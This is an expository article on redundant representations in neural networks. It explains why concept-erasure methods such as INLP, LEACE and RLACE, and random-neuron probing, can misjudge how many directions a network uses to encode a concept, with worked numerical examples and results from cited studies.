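# Redundant representations in neural networks and why a small probed subspace can miss the code a network uses

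## How networks represent concepts and what redundancy means

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. These numbers encode information about the input, such as that a noun is plural or that a sentence is in French. A layer's representation of a concept is redundant when later layers don't need all of it, so a researcher can remove part of it and barely change the network's behaviour. This matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, because researchers usually locate a concept by finding a small part of a layer from which they can read it. If the representation is redundant, that part may be only a fragment of what the network uses.

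### Activations, directions and probes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word). A layer of width *d* produces *d* numbers, which specify a point in *d*-dimensional space. Large language models have widths in the thousands, but a three-dimensional activation vector, such as h = (3, 1, 2), is enough to show the operations.

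In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's work as two additions. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

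h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old)).

If the stream holds (1, 1, 0) and attention adds (2, 0, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 0, 1), the result is (3, 1, 2). What an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and several layers can write the same information.

A direction is a vector of length 1. For example, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. An activation's value along a direction is their dot product, so the activation h = (3, 1, 2) has the value h·w = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6 along w. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions, and its rank is the number of those directions that are linearly independent. The directions w and v = (0, 0, 1) span a plane of rank 2. Adding the vector w + v leaves the rank at 2 because the plane already contains it.

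A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. It multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and checks the sign. With weights w and constant −2, the example scores 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, which is positive, so the probe predicts that the concept is present. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give parts of speech as a typical target. The probe receives the vector for each word in a sentence and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. The mean difference, which gives a direction without any training, is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. If those averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the mean difference is (2, 0, 2), which becomes (0.71, 0, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. A probe's weights and the mean difference can point in quite different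 directions, even on the same data.

Deletion, or ablation, removes a direction's contribution from the activations while the network runs:

h' = h − (h·w)w.

In the example, h' = (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose value along w is zero. For a subspace of rank *k*, choose *k* mutually perpendicular directions that span it, set them as the columns of a matrix W, and subtract all the contributions at once:

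h' = h − WWᵀh = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·w_k)w_k.

Deleting both w and v leaves (1.44, −1.08, 0). The directions have to be perpendicular, since otherwise the formula subtracts their shared part twice.

Deleting w makes the probe above score −2 on every input, so that probe becomes useless. A new probe trained on the edited activations may still work, and training one is called a refit check. Linear erasure methods aim for a stricter result, that no linear classifier beats a constant guess.

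### Local, distributed and replicated codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, or neuron. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

Their example is a network that maps the spelling of a word to its meaning. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, for instance all the four-letter words with a given first letter, and sends input to every feature of meaning that any word in its set has. So the word "cat" also sends some input to the features of other words. But a feature switches on only if every active middle unit supports it, and the features of "cat" are the only ones sure to pass. Any other feature passes by accident with probability

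f = (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1))^k,

where *p* is the share of words that have the feature, *n* is the number of words in each set and *k* is the number of active middle units. With p = 0.1, n = 5 and k = 6, the chance is about 0.17 percent. Take away one of the six units and it rises to about 0.48 percent. No word disappears, and the output just gets a little less reliable.

A trained network behaved in the same way. Hinton and colleagues taught a network with 20 middle units to give the meanings of 20 three-letter strings, and it was correct 99.9 percent of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, rather than making the network lose one word entirely. Researchers call this gradual decline under damage graceful degradation. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the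 meaning of a different word. When the researchers added noise to the connections and retrained the network on only some of the words, it improved on the omitted words too. This is a subtler sign of a distributed code, because the omitted words would not have improved if each word had its own unit.

Graceful degradation alone does not reveal which kind of code a network uses. A replicated code also survives damage, because it contains several copies of the same signal and each copy suffices alone. Researchers can tell the difference by reading single units. One unit of a replicated code indicates the concept as well as all of them together, but when the code combines many weak signals, any single unit is a poor guide. Suppose 101 units each indicate a concept correctly 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of all 101 is right about 98 percent of the time, and losing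 50 of them lowers that only to about 93 percent.

A concept can be spread over many units without being spread over many directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes "A and B". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of A and B. If the first neuron held A, copying its value from a run where both inputs are true into a run where only B is true would flip the output to true. The output doesn't flip until the rotation is undone and the first coordinate is swapped instead. Each input therefore occupies a single direction, even though it is spread over both neurons.

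Copies can mislead in the same way. Let a concept c be +1 or −1, and let a layer contain it twice, as h = (c, c). A probe that reads only the first coordinate classifies c perfectly. If we delete that coordinate, a refitted probe does just as well with the second, which suggests a code of at least two directions. But deleting the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0, 0), which removes both copies at once. The first probe's training did not favour the diagonal, because many weightings of the two coordinates classify these data perfectly. Some of the redundancy that an experiment reports can therefore come from how the probe's direction was chosen.

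### The linear representation hypothesis

Research that uses probes and deletions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept a network uses has such a direction, and a weak version, in which some do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

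The strong version is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Claims about redundancy should be just as specific, because a concept could be compact in one layer and spread out in the next.

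Superposition is the related idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, and deleting one also removes a little of the others it overlaps with. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Superposition is a reason not to assume that networks are redundant by default, because when a network is short of dimensions, using several for one concept leaves fewer for others. Redundancy and superposition can still coexist, since a space of thousands of dimensions has many nearly perpendicular directions.

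### Four ways a deletion can look harmless

Suppose a probe can detect that a sentence's subject is plural from a few directions in a language model's activation space. If a researcher deletes those directions and the model still writes "are" where it should, there are at least four possible explanations.

The layer may contain more than one copy of the signal. If so, the deletion removed one copy and left another intact, and refitting the probe at the same layer would find the remaining copy.

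A network may use a distributed code of high rank, meaning one that needs many directions whatever axes are chosen. Suppose a layer holds the concept as (c, 0) in questions and as (0, c) in statements. Deleting the diagonal direction, (1, 1), does not remove the concept. Questions become (c/2, −c/2) and statements become (−c/2, c/2), so a later layer that has access to whether the sentence is a question can still recover c exactly. Removing the concept requires deleting both directions. In a realistic case, the code might use dozens of directions, of which the probe found only three.

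A correlated concept may substitute for the deleted one. If the subject was "these keys", the activation also encodes the word "these", which nearly always goes with a plural. A refit check succeeds in this case too, so it can't distinguish a correlated concept from a second copy of the deleted one. Sentences that break the correlation can be used to distinguish them. For example, "the keys" and "the key" differ in number but share a determiner, so the determiner can't substitute for number.

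Alternatively, later layers may compute the concept again. Even if a new probe finds nothing at the layer where the deletion took place, a later attention module could attend to the token "keys" and write plurality into the residual stream again. Probes at later layers would then detect the concept.

Copies and a high-rank code describe how the layer encodes the concept. A stand-in depends on the data as well as the network, and recomputation depends on the rest of the network. A paper that reports only that behaviour survived a deletion has therefore not shown that the probed layer is redundant.

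### Readable, used, necessary, sufficient

All four explanations assume that the network uses the concept, which it may not. A probe is a separate classifier with its own training, and it succeeds whenever the activations contain enough information, whether or not any later layer depends on that information. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of image-captioning systems, in which developers attach a language model to a frozen image network and train the language model to write captions. The language model is formally a very powerful probe, but its skill at captions is not evidence that the image network contained captions. Using only linear probes reduces the danger that the probe computes the concept itself, but it does not show that the network uses the concept.

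Low probe accuracy also doesn't show that a network lacks the information. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black from white stones only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but accuracy reached 99 percent when the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours". The model had encoded the color of each stone relative to the player whose turn it was.

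Showing that a network uses a subspace requires an intervention, which can test whether the subspace is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A subspace is necessary if the network fails without it. Researchers test this by deleting the subspace, and they need to compare the result with deleting a random subspace of the same rank, because removing any large enough piece of an activation does damage. A subspace is sufficient if changing it alone changes the behaviour as expected. Researchers test this by swapping in its value from another input, as Geiger and colleagues did with their two neurons.

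Redundancy can make a part of the representation fail tests of both necessity and sufficiency, even when the network uses it. In the example h = (c, c), suppose the next layer acts on the sign of the sum of the two copies. Deleting the first copy changes the sum from 2c to c, which has the same sign, so the copy is not necessary. Changing only the first copy from −1 to +1 makes the sum zero and does not flip the output, so on this test the copy is not sufficient either, although it supplied half of the signal. If the next layer instead responded whenever either copy was positive, the same change would flip the output, and the copy would count as sufficient but still not necessary. The results therefore depend on how later layers combine the parts, which the experimenter usually does not know.

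A successful intervention also doesn't show that a concept's whole representation has been found. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. When a probe finds a concept in a few directions, we want to know how much of the network's own code it has found. That code consists of the features of the activations that later layers use in ordinary operation, whether or not a probe can read them.

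## How many directions must be deleted to make a concept unreadable

Researchers can measure how much of a layer a concept occupies by deleting directions one at a time until no new probe can find the concept, and counting the deletions. A high count suggests that the layer holds the concept in many places. But the count also depends on how the researcher picks each direction, and a good choice gives a low count in any network.

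### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two values, INLP has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and scale its weights to a direction w₁.
2. Delete w₁ from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and delete its direction too.
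4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commoner class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the deleted ones, because the edited activations no longer vary along them. If each round deletes one direction, *n* rounds delete an *n*-dimensional subspace. A probe for *k* classes has *k* weight vectors, so each round can delete up to *k* directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors computed from which words occur together. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the line between those two words, and added 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated the two gendered groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3 percent after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at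 80.7 percent. The researchers also ran 300 rounds on biographies encoded by the language model BERT. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace.

The number of directions deleted may not measure redundancy, although it is often read that way. Each round amounts to a successful refit check, in which the researcher deletes one direction and finds the concept again in another perpendicular to it, so the rounds seem to count copies. But Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male or female by their position along a single direction, and they describe the later rounds as finding other directions that correlate with that labelling.

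### The equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that deleting a handful of directions is always enough to stop linear probes from reading a concept.

1. The activations are as bad as any data could be for predicting the class with a linear predictor.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.
3. Every class has the same average activation.
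4. Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.
5. Every linear predictor gives each class the same average score.

Researchers usually train probes with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A loss is the penalty for a prediction, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never greater than the average of their penalties.

The step from condition 3 to condition 2 uses Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number. Take a linear predictor with score Ah + b, and let μ be the overall average activation. For the inputs in class *z*,

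E[L(Ah + b, z) | z] ≥ L(A·E[h | z] + b, z) = L(Aμ + b, z).

The inequality holds because replacing each activation with its class average can't raise the loss. The equality holds because every class average is μ. The predictor's loss, averaged over the classes, is therefore no lower than that of a predictor that outputs the constant Aμ + b for every input.

The converse follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights on the activations, evaluated at the best constant guess. With two classes, the second making up a share *p* of the data, this gradient is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations of the first and second class. If the constant guess is optimal, the gradient is zero, so the averages are equal.

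Deleting a subspace that contains all the differences between the class averages is enough to erase a concept linearly. The differences among *k* averages span at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so deleting *k* − 1 directions is always enough, and a concept with two values needs only one. In a test with 18 part-of-speech tags, Belrose and colleagues erased the tags from a BERT layer by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a new probe still predicted the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

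The theorem is the most serious objection to inferring redundancy from the number of directions INLP deletes. It also means that when a single deletion makes gender linearly unreadable, this is no evidence that the network stores gender compactly, because one deletion would be enough even if the layer held a thousand copies.

### Why a good probe gives a poor direction to delete

A two-unit example shows how INLP overshoots. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a layer produce

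h = (y + 0.5e₁, y + e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise. Both units carry y, but the second is twice as noisy. The best probe weights each unit by its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/1 = 1. Its score is 4h₁ + h₂ = 5y + 2e₁ + e₂, whose noise has a standard deviation of √5. The signal is therefore 2.24 standard deviations from zero, and the probe is right 98.7 percent of the time.

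Now delete the probe's direction, (4, 1). The activation can still vary along the perpendicular direction (1, −4), where its value is proportional to

h₁ − 4h₂ = −3y + 0.5e₁ − 4e₂.

The noise here has a standard deviation of 4.03, so a new probe is right about 77 percent of the time. INLP would need a second round, which would delete the entire space. If we instead delete the mean difference, (1, 1), only h₁ − h₂ = 0.5e₁ − e₂ remains. This doesn't contain y, so every probe falls to chance. Deleting (1, 1, …, 1) would do the same for a thousand units that each held y plus their own noise.

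The probe's direction differs from the mean difference because a probe is trained to find the direction with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which gives little weight to noisy units even when they carry the concept. The mean difference includes every unit whose average activation differs between the classes, however noisy the unit is. Small variations on the example show that the number of directions INLP deletes depends on how much these two directions differ.

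| Activation | Units that carry y | Best probe | Its accuracy | New probe's accuracy after deleting it | INLP rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (y + 0.5e₁, e₂) | 1 | (1, 0) | 97.7% | 50% | 1 |
| (y + e₁, y + e₂) | 2 | (1, 1) | 92.1% | 50% | 1 |
| (y + 0.5e₁, y + e₂) | 2 | (4, 1) | 98.7% | 77% | 2 |
| (y + e₁, e₁) | 1 | (1, −1) | 100% | 69% | 2 |

When two units carry y with equal noise, INLP finishes in one round, so the number of rounds doesn't reveal the duplication. In the last row, only one unit carries y, and the other holds a copy of its noise. The best probe subtracts the noise, so its direction tilts away from the unit that carries y, and INLP takes two rounds even though there is no redundancy. In all four cases, deleting the mean-difference direction erases y in one step.

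### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the class averages equal, and some do more damage than others. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least:

r(h) = h − S⁻¹QS(h − μ).

S is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. Q is the projection onto the directions along which the whitened activations covary with the class labels. So the formula centres the activation on its average, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the labels, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of S⁻¹.)

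For two classes this reduces to a simpler form. Let m be the mean difference and p the weights of a probe trained by least squares. Then

r(h) = h − [p·(h − μ) / p·m] m.

LEACE uses the probe, where noise interferes least, to estimate how strongly the concept is present, and then subtracts along the mean difference. In the two-unit example, it subtracts (4h₁ + h₂)/5 from both units. This moves an activation by a mean squared distance of 2.4, compared with 2.63 for ordinary deletion of (1, 1), and both edits remove y completely. LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning it doesn't subtract at right angles to the space it leaves behind. Erasing a concept determines only what the edit must remove, so Belrose and colleagues get a smaller change than a perpendicular projection gives by also choosing which subspace to keep. Earlier researchers had assumed that a perpendicular projection must do the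 least damage, since it moves a point to the nearest place in a given subspace.

### One deletion on real data

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tried mean projection on the same GloVe words. This method deletes the direction between the class means. One deletion reduced a new linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. With the neutral words as a third class, two deletions reduced accuracy to about 34 percent, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and INLP took 12 rounds to reach a similar level. They attribute INLP's extra rounds to its probe, a support vector machine, whose boundary depends mostly on the examples closest to the opposite class.

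One argument for INLP's extra rounds is that they remove subtler traces of gender. INLP improved two other measures more than mean projection did. On SimLex-999, the correlation between the similarity of word vectors and people's judgements of similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 with INLP, but only to 0.385 with mean projection. INLP also did better on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close male and female names are to stereotyped words, such as those for careers and family.

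To find out why, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 random deletions, and repeated this 500 times. The SimLex-999 score averaged 0.478, with a 95 percent interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's score. Random deletions alone reached 0.447. Most of INLP's gain came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the linear signal for gender was nearly gone. On the three WEAT tests, mean projection plus random deletions matched INLP on one, did slightly worse on another, and ended near zero on the third, where INLP had overshot into the opposite bias. The later INLP rounds therefore had much the same effect as random deletions. They also disturbed unrelated words. INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while mean projection changed 8.

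Outliers can make mean projection less effective by dragging a class's average away from most of its points. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. Suppose one class has nine points at +1 and one at −9, and the other has nine at −1 and one at +9. Both averages are zero, so no weight on this coordinate lowers the cross-entropy loss, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90 percent of the points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a version that uses a kind of multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes too much computation to find exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

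*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with INLP, reaches a similar conclusion by treating erasure as a game between two players. One chooses the weights of a linear predictor to minimise its loss, and the other chooses *k* directions to delete to maximise that loss. For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, and the best direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the target. INLP's first step instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, which are that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The two directions differ in the same way as (1, 1) and (4, 1).

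The game has no such formula for classification. The set of allowed deletions is also hard to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The researchers' method, RLACE, adds those averages to the set, improves each player's choice in small alternating steps, and then converts the result back to a projection. The researchers compressed BERT vectors for biographies to 300 dimensions, and a linear classifier identified gender from them with 99.32 percent accuracy. Deleting one direction with RLACE reduced that to 52.48 percent, slightly below the 53.52 percent achieved by always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy was 98.98 percent after one round of INLP and 53.21 percent after 100 rounds. The 100 rounds of INLP also lowered the accuracy of predicting profession from 79.14 to 71.94 percent, while RLACE's one deletion left it at 78.86 percent.

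Ravfogel and colleagues revised the 2020 hypothesis that capturing gender takes multiple directions. Their GloVe results also show that the number of deletions INLP needs is unstable. In their runs, INLP had not reached the majority rate after 20 deletions, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only 14 on essentially the same task.

### Probes that pick up correlated features

INLP can also overcount directions because its probes can use features that are only correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probes can do this even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy.

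Some probes are trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose a layer represents biographies, and its first coordinate encodes the person's profession as ±1. The second coordinate encodes gender, as ±1 for a few borderline biographies and ±3 for the rest. Profession matches gender in the borderline cases and is unrelated to it in the rest. A probe for gender that uses only the second coordinate is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, because the borderline cases are now that far from the boundary and no other example is closer. A margin-maximising probe therefore chooses this direction, which gives profession as much weight as gender, only because the two coincide in a few examples.

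Deleting this direction mixes gender into the first coordinate, which becomes (profession − gender)/2. For someone with profession +1, that coordinate is now −1 if their gender value is +3, and 2 if it is −3. A profession classifier that used to work equally well for men and women now gives them different results. The deletion also leaves most of the gender signal in place, so INLP runs another round.

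Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that ignored the concept from the start because each was trained on examples with a single value of the concept. A correct eraser should not affect such a classifier. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every correlation between negation and contradiction they tried except zero. On a synthetic dataset in which task and concept agreed 80 percent of the time, they stopped INLP as soon as the task accuracy dropped. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on the concept, so changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points.

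Erasing the mean difference has the same problem. If profession correlates with gender in the data, the average man and the average woman also differ in the profession coordinate, so the mean difference points partly along it. Erasure has to remove that component, because otherwise a probe could still predict gender from profession. Low-rank erasure therefore limits how much other information is lost, but it can't separate a concept from its correlates without data in which they are uncorrelated.

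### Codes that change with context

The theorem shows that deleting one direction can always erase a binary concept for linear probes over a whole dataset. But a network's later layers are not such probes, which matters for the high-rank code described earlier, where the network stores a concept in different coordinates for questions and statements.

The layer produces (y, 0) in context A and (0, y) in context B, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the two contexts are equally common. The class averages are (½, ½) and (−½, −½), so their difference is (1, 1). Deleting that direction makes both averages zero. A linear probe across both contexts is then at chance, because the point (½, −½) is equally likely to come from y = +1 in context A or y = −1 in context B.

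But a later layer with access to the context can still recover y perfectly. For example, if a third coordinate c is +1 in A and −1 in B, then y = c(h₁ − h₂) in both contexts. The concept has been erased by the linear standard, even though the activations still contain everything the network needs to compute y.

The theorem still helps if we apply it within each context. The mean difference is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so making y unreadable in both takes two deletions. In general, *m* contexts and *k* classes need at most *m*(*k* − 1) deletions. A network that uses the same directions in every context needs only *k* − 1, so we can learn something about the code from this count, unlike the count for the whole dataset. But it doesn't detect copies, because deleting a single direction can still erase all of them within a context. The researcher also has to know which contexts matter.

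Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that gender could be unreadable across a set of biographies but still readable among the nurses. They therefore trained each round's probe on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. This partly explains why they used so many rounds on BERT, but it does not explain as many as 300, because 28 directions would have been enough to equalise the averages within each of the 28 professions. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with one mean projection per profession, they got broadly comparable accuracy and bias.

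*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks whether a concept is still readable after linear erasure, using a separate linear probe within each class of the main task and also a nonlinear probe. Its results on preserving the task apply at a matched level of linear leakage and don't guarantee that the concept has been completely removed.

### Nonlinear readers

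A nonlinear classifier can distinguish two classes even when their average activations are equal. If one class sits at ±2 and the other at ±1, both averages are zero, but squaring the activation gives 4 for the first class and 1 for the second. In the GloVe experiments, small neural networks still identified gender with 85.0 percent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, 81.6 percent after mean projection and more than 90 percent after RLACE. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so none of these methods guarantees that those layers can't read the concept.

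*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) was an early attempt to make the erasure nonlinear too. It applies the RLACE game after mapping the vectors into a richer space of nonlinear features. But a classifier that is nonlinear in that new space may still recover the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that linear erasure there would guarantee full protection only if the mapped data were roughly Gaussian. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it.

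Full protection requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of the concept, so their entire distribution, not just its average, must be the same for every class. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the activations and the concept are independent. After each step, it rearranges what is left so that the useful information is easier to preserve. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may not have the same number of dimensions as its input, in which case a researcher can't simply put the edited vector back into the network. MANCE can be combined with any eraser, and it restricts each edit to the region that natural activations occupy.

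*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that after perfect erasure, an edited activation can retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the activation X that remains once we know the concept A. For example, if a layer has eight equally likely activations, four for each value of a binary concept, then an activation carries three bits and the edited version can keep at most two. For some distributions of activations and concepts, perfect erasure has to remove more information than this bound requires.

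*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for removing a concept while keeping all other information. An encoder is trained to turn the activation into a new vector, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that vector plus the concept's value. The condition is met if the new vector is independent of the concept and the activation is rebuilt perfectly. The proof assumes that the activation combines the concept with other information that is independent of it, which is seldom exactly true of real data. It also doesn't show that training will meet the condition. On BERT biographies, the method reduced gender accuracy to about 56 percent and kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, while the best version of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61 percent for the same level of leakage. On LLaMA vectors, profession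 accuracy was about 81 percent, but gender accuracy was still about 63 percent.

These methods replace the layer's coordinates with new ones, so they can't show how many of the original directions carried the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) comes closer, because its method, LEOPARD, only deletes directions. LEOPARD searches for a subspace whose removal makes the classes' whole distributions match, while mean projection matches only their averages. The number of deletions then depends on how the layer arranges the concept as well as on how many classes there are. In the first example above, one deletion is enough to meet this stricter standard. In the second, if the layer also encodes the context, removing y while keeping the context takes two. On real data, however, the researcher has to set the number of deleted directions, or rank, in advance. Saillenfest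 and Lemberger find no rank that is best in general, because deleting more directions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the layer.

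## Reading a concept from different parts of a layer

Researchers can also look for redundancy without deleting anything, by training probes on subsets of a layer's neurons. If probes can detect a concept from many different subsets, the information is available in many parts of the layer, but this doesn't show that it occupies many directions.

### Random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested this on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They picked neurons at random from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and trained a linear probe on them to classify images from a different dataset. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, a probe on 20 percent of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, came within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of a probe on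 the whole layer.

Accuracy varied little between random subsets of neurons, so the information can't be confined to just a few neurons. If one neuron held all of it, four out of five subsets would leave out that neuron and fail. Even if ten neurons each held a copy, about 11 percent of subsets would leave out all ten.

Nanda and colleagues call this pattern diffused redundancy and measure it as

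DR = 1 − f/N,

where *N* is the number of neurons in the layer and *f* is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a chosen share δ of the full layer's accuracy. Suppose the full layer is right 90 percent of the time and δ is 0.9. The subsets must then average 81 percent, and if 205 of 2,048 neurons are enough, DR is 0.90. A layer has 2^N subsets, so the researchers sampled five at each of several sizes. With δ = 0.9, they got these values:

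| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A layer's redundancy depends on the task. ResNet50 can lose 90 percent of its neurons on CIFAR10 and still do nearly as well, but only 20 percent on Flowers. Wider layers also score as more redundant, partly because roughly 100 to 200 neurons were enough for CIFAR10 in every network, and that is a smaller share of a wider layer. When the researchers dropped neurons, the added errors were mostly in a few classes, so a subset that does nearly as well overall may have lost much of the information about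 those classes.

Networks had more diffused redundancy if they trained on a larger version of ImageNet, or on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). Versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers had less, and a layer of eight neurons needed over 90 percent of them. Varying the strength of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, although dropout might be expected to spread information across neurons. Nanda and colleagues suspect that diffused redundancy is inevitable in a wide enough layer.

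Like other probing results, these don't show what the network uses. The ImageNet networks, for example, weren't trained to sort images into the categories of the Flowers dataset.

### Why a random subset can be enough

Random subsets can succeed even when a concept occupies a single direction. Let y be +1 or −1, and let each of 1,000 neurons produce

hᵢ = 0.2y + eᵢ,

where the eᵢ are independent standard normal noise. The best probe on one neuron is right 58 percent of the time. With 25 neurons it is right 84 percent of the time, and with 200 it reaches 99.8 percent. We could split the layer into five separate sets of 200 and read y from each. Yet, as in the earlier two-unit example, deleting the one direction (1, 1, …, 1) removes y from the whole layer.

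The same thing can happen without noise if the layer varies in only a few dimensions. Suppose two independent quantities, a and b, determine four neurons:

h = (a + b, a − b, 2a + b, a + 3b).

Any of the six pairs of neurons is enough to solve for a and b, but deleting the direction (1, 1, 2, 1) still removes a completely. In general, if a layer's activations lie in an *r*-dimensional subspace, almost any *r* neurons determine all the others.

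Wide networks come close to this. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) used a linear map to predict a network's whole last hidden layer from a random chunk of its neurons. Above a critical chunk size, the prediction was almost perfect and the remaining errors behaved like independent noise, so the paper describes such chunks as clones of the full layer. A later thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), adds that the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the chunk size, as it would when averaging independent estimates. If a linear map can rebuild the layer from *w* neurons, nearly all of the layer's variation lies in at most *w* dimensions, so a layer with many clones can still vary along only a few dimensions.

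Nanda and colleagues found similar evidence by comparing random neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A probe on *k* random neurons performed worse than a probe on the top *k* components when *k* was below about 20 percent of the layer, and closely matched it above that. So a large enough random subset of neurons captures roughly as much of the variation as any set of the same number of directions could.

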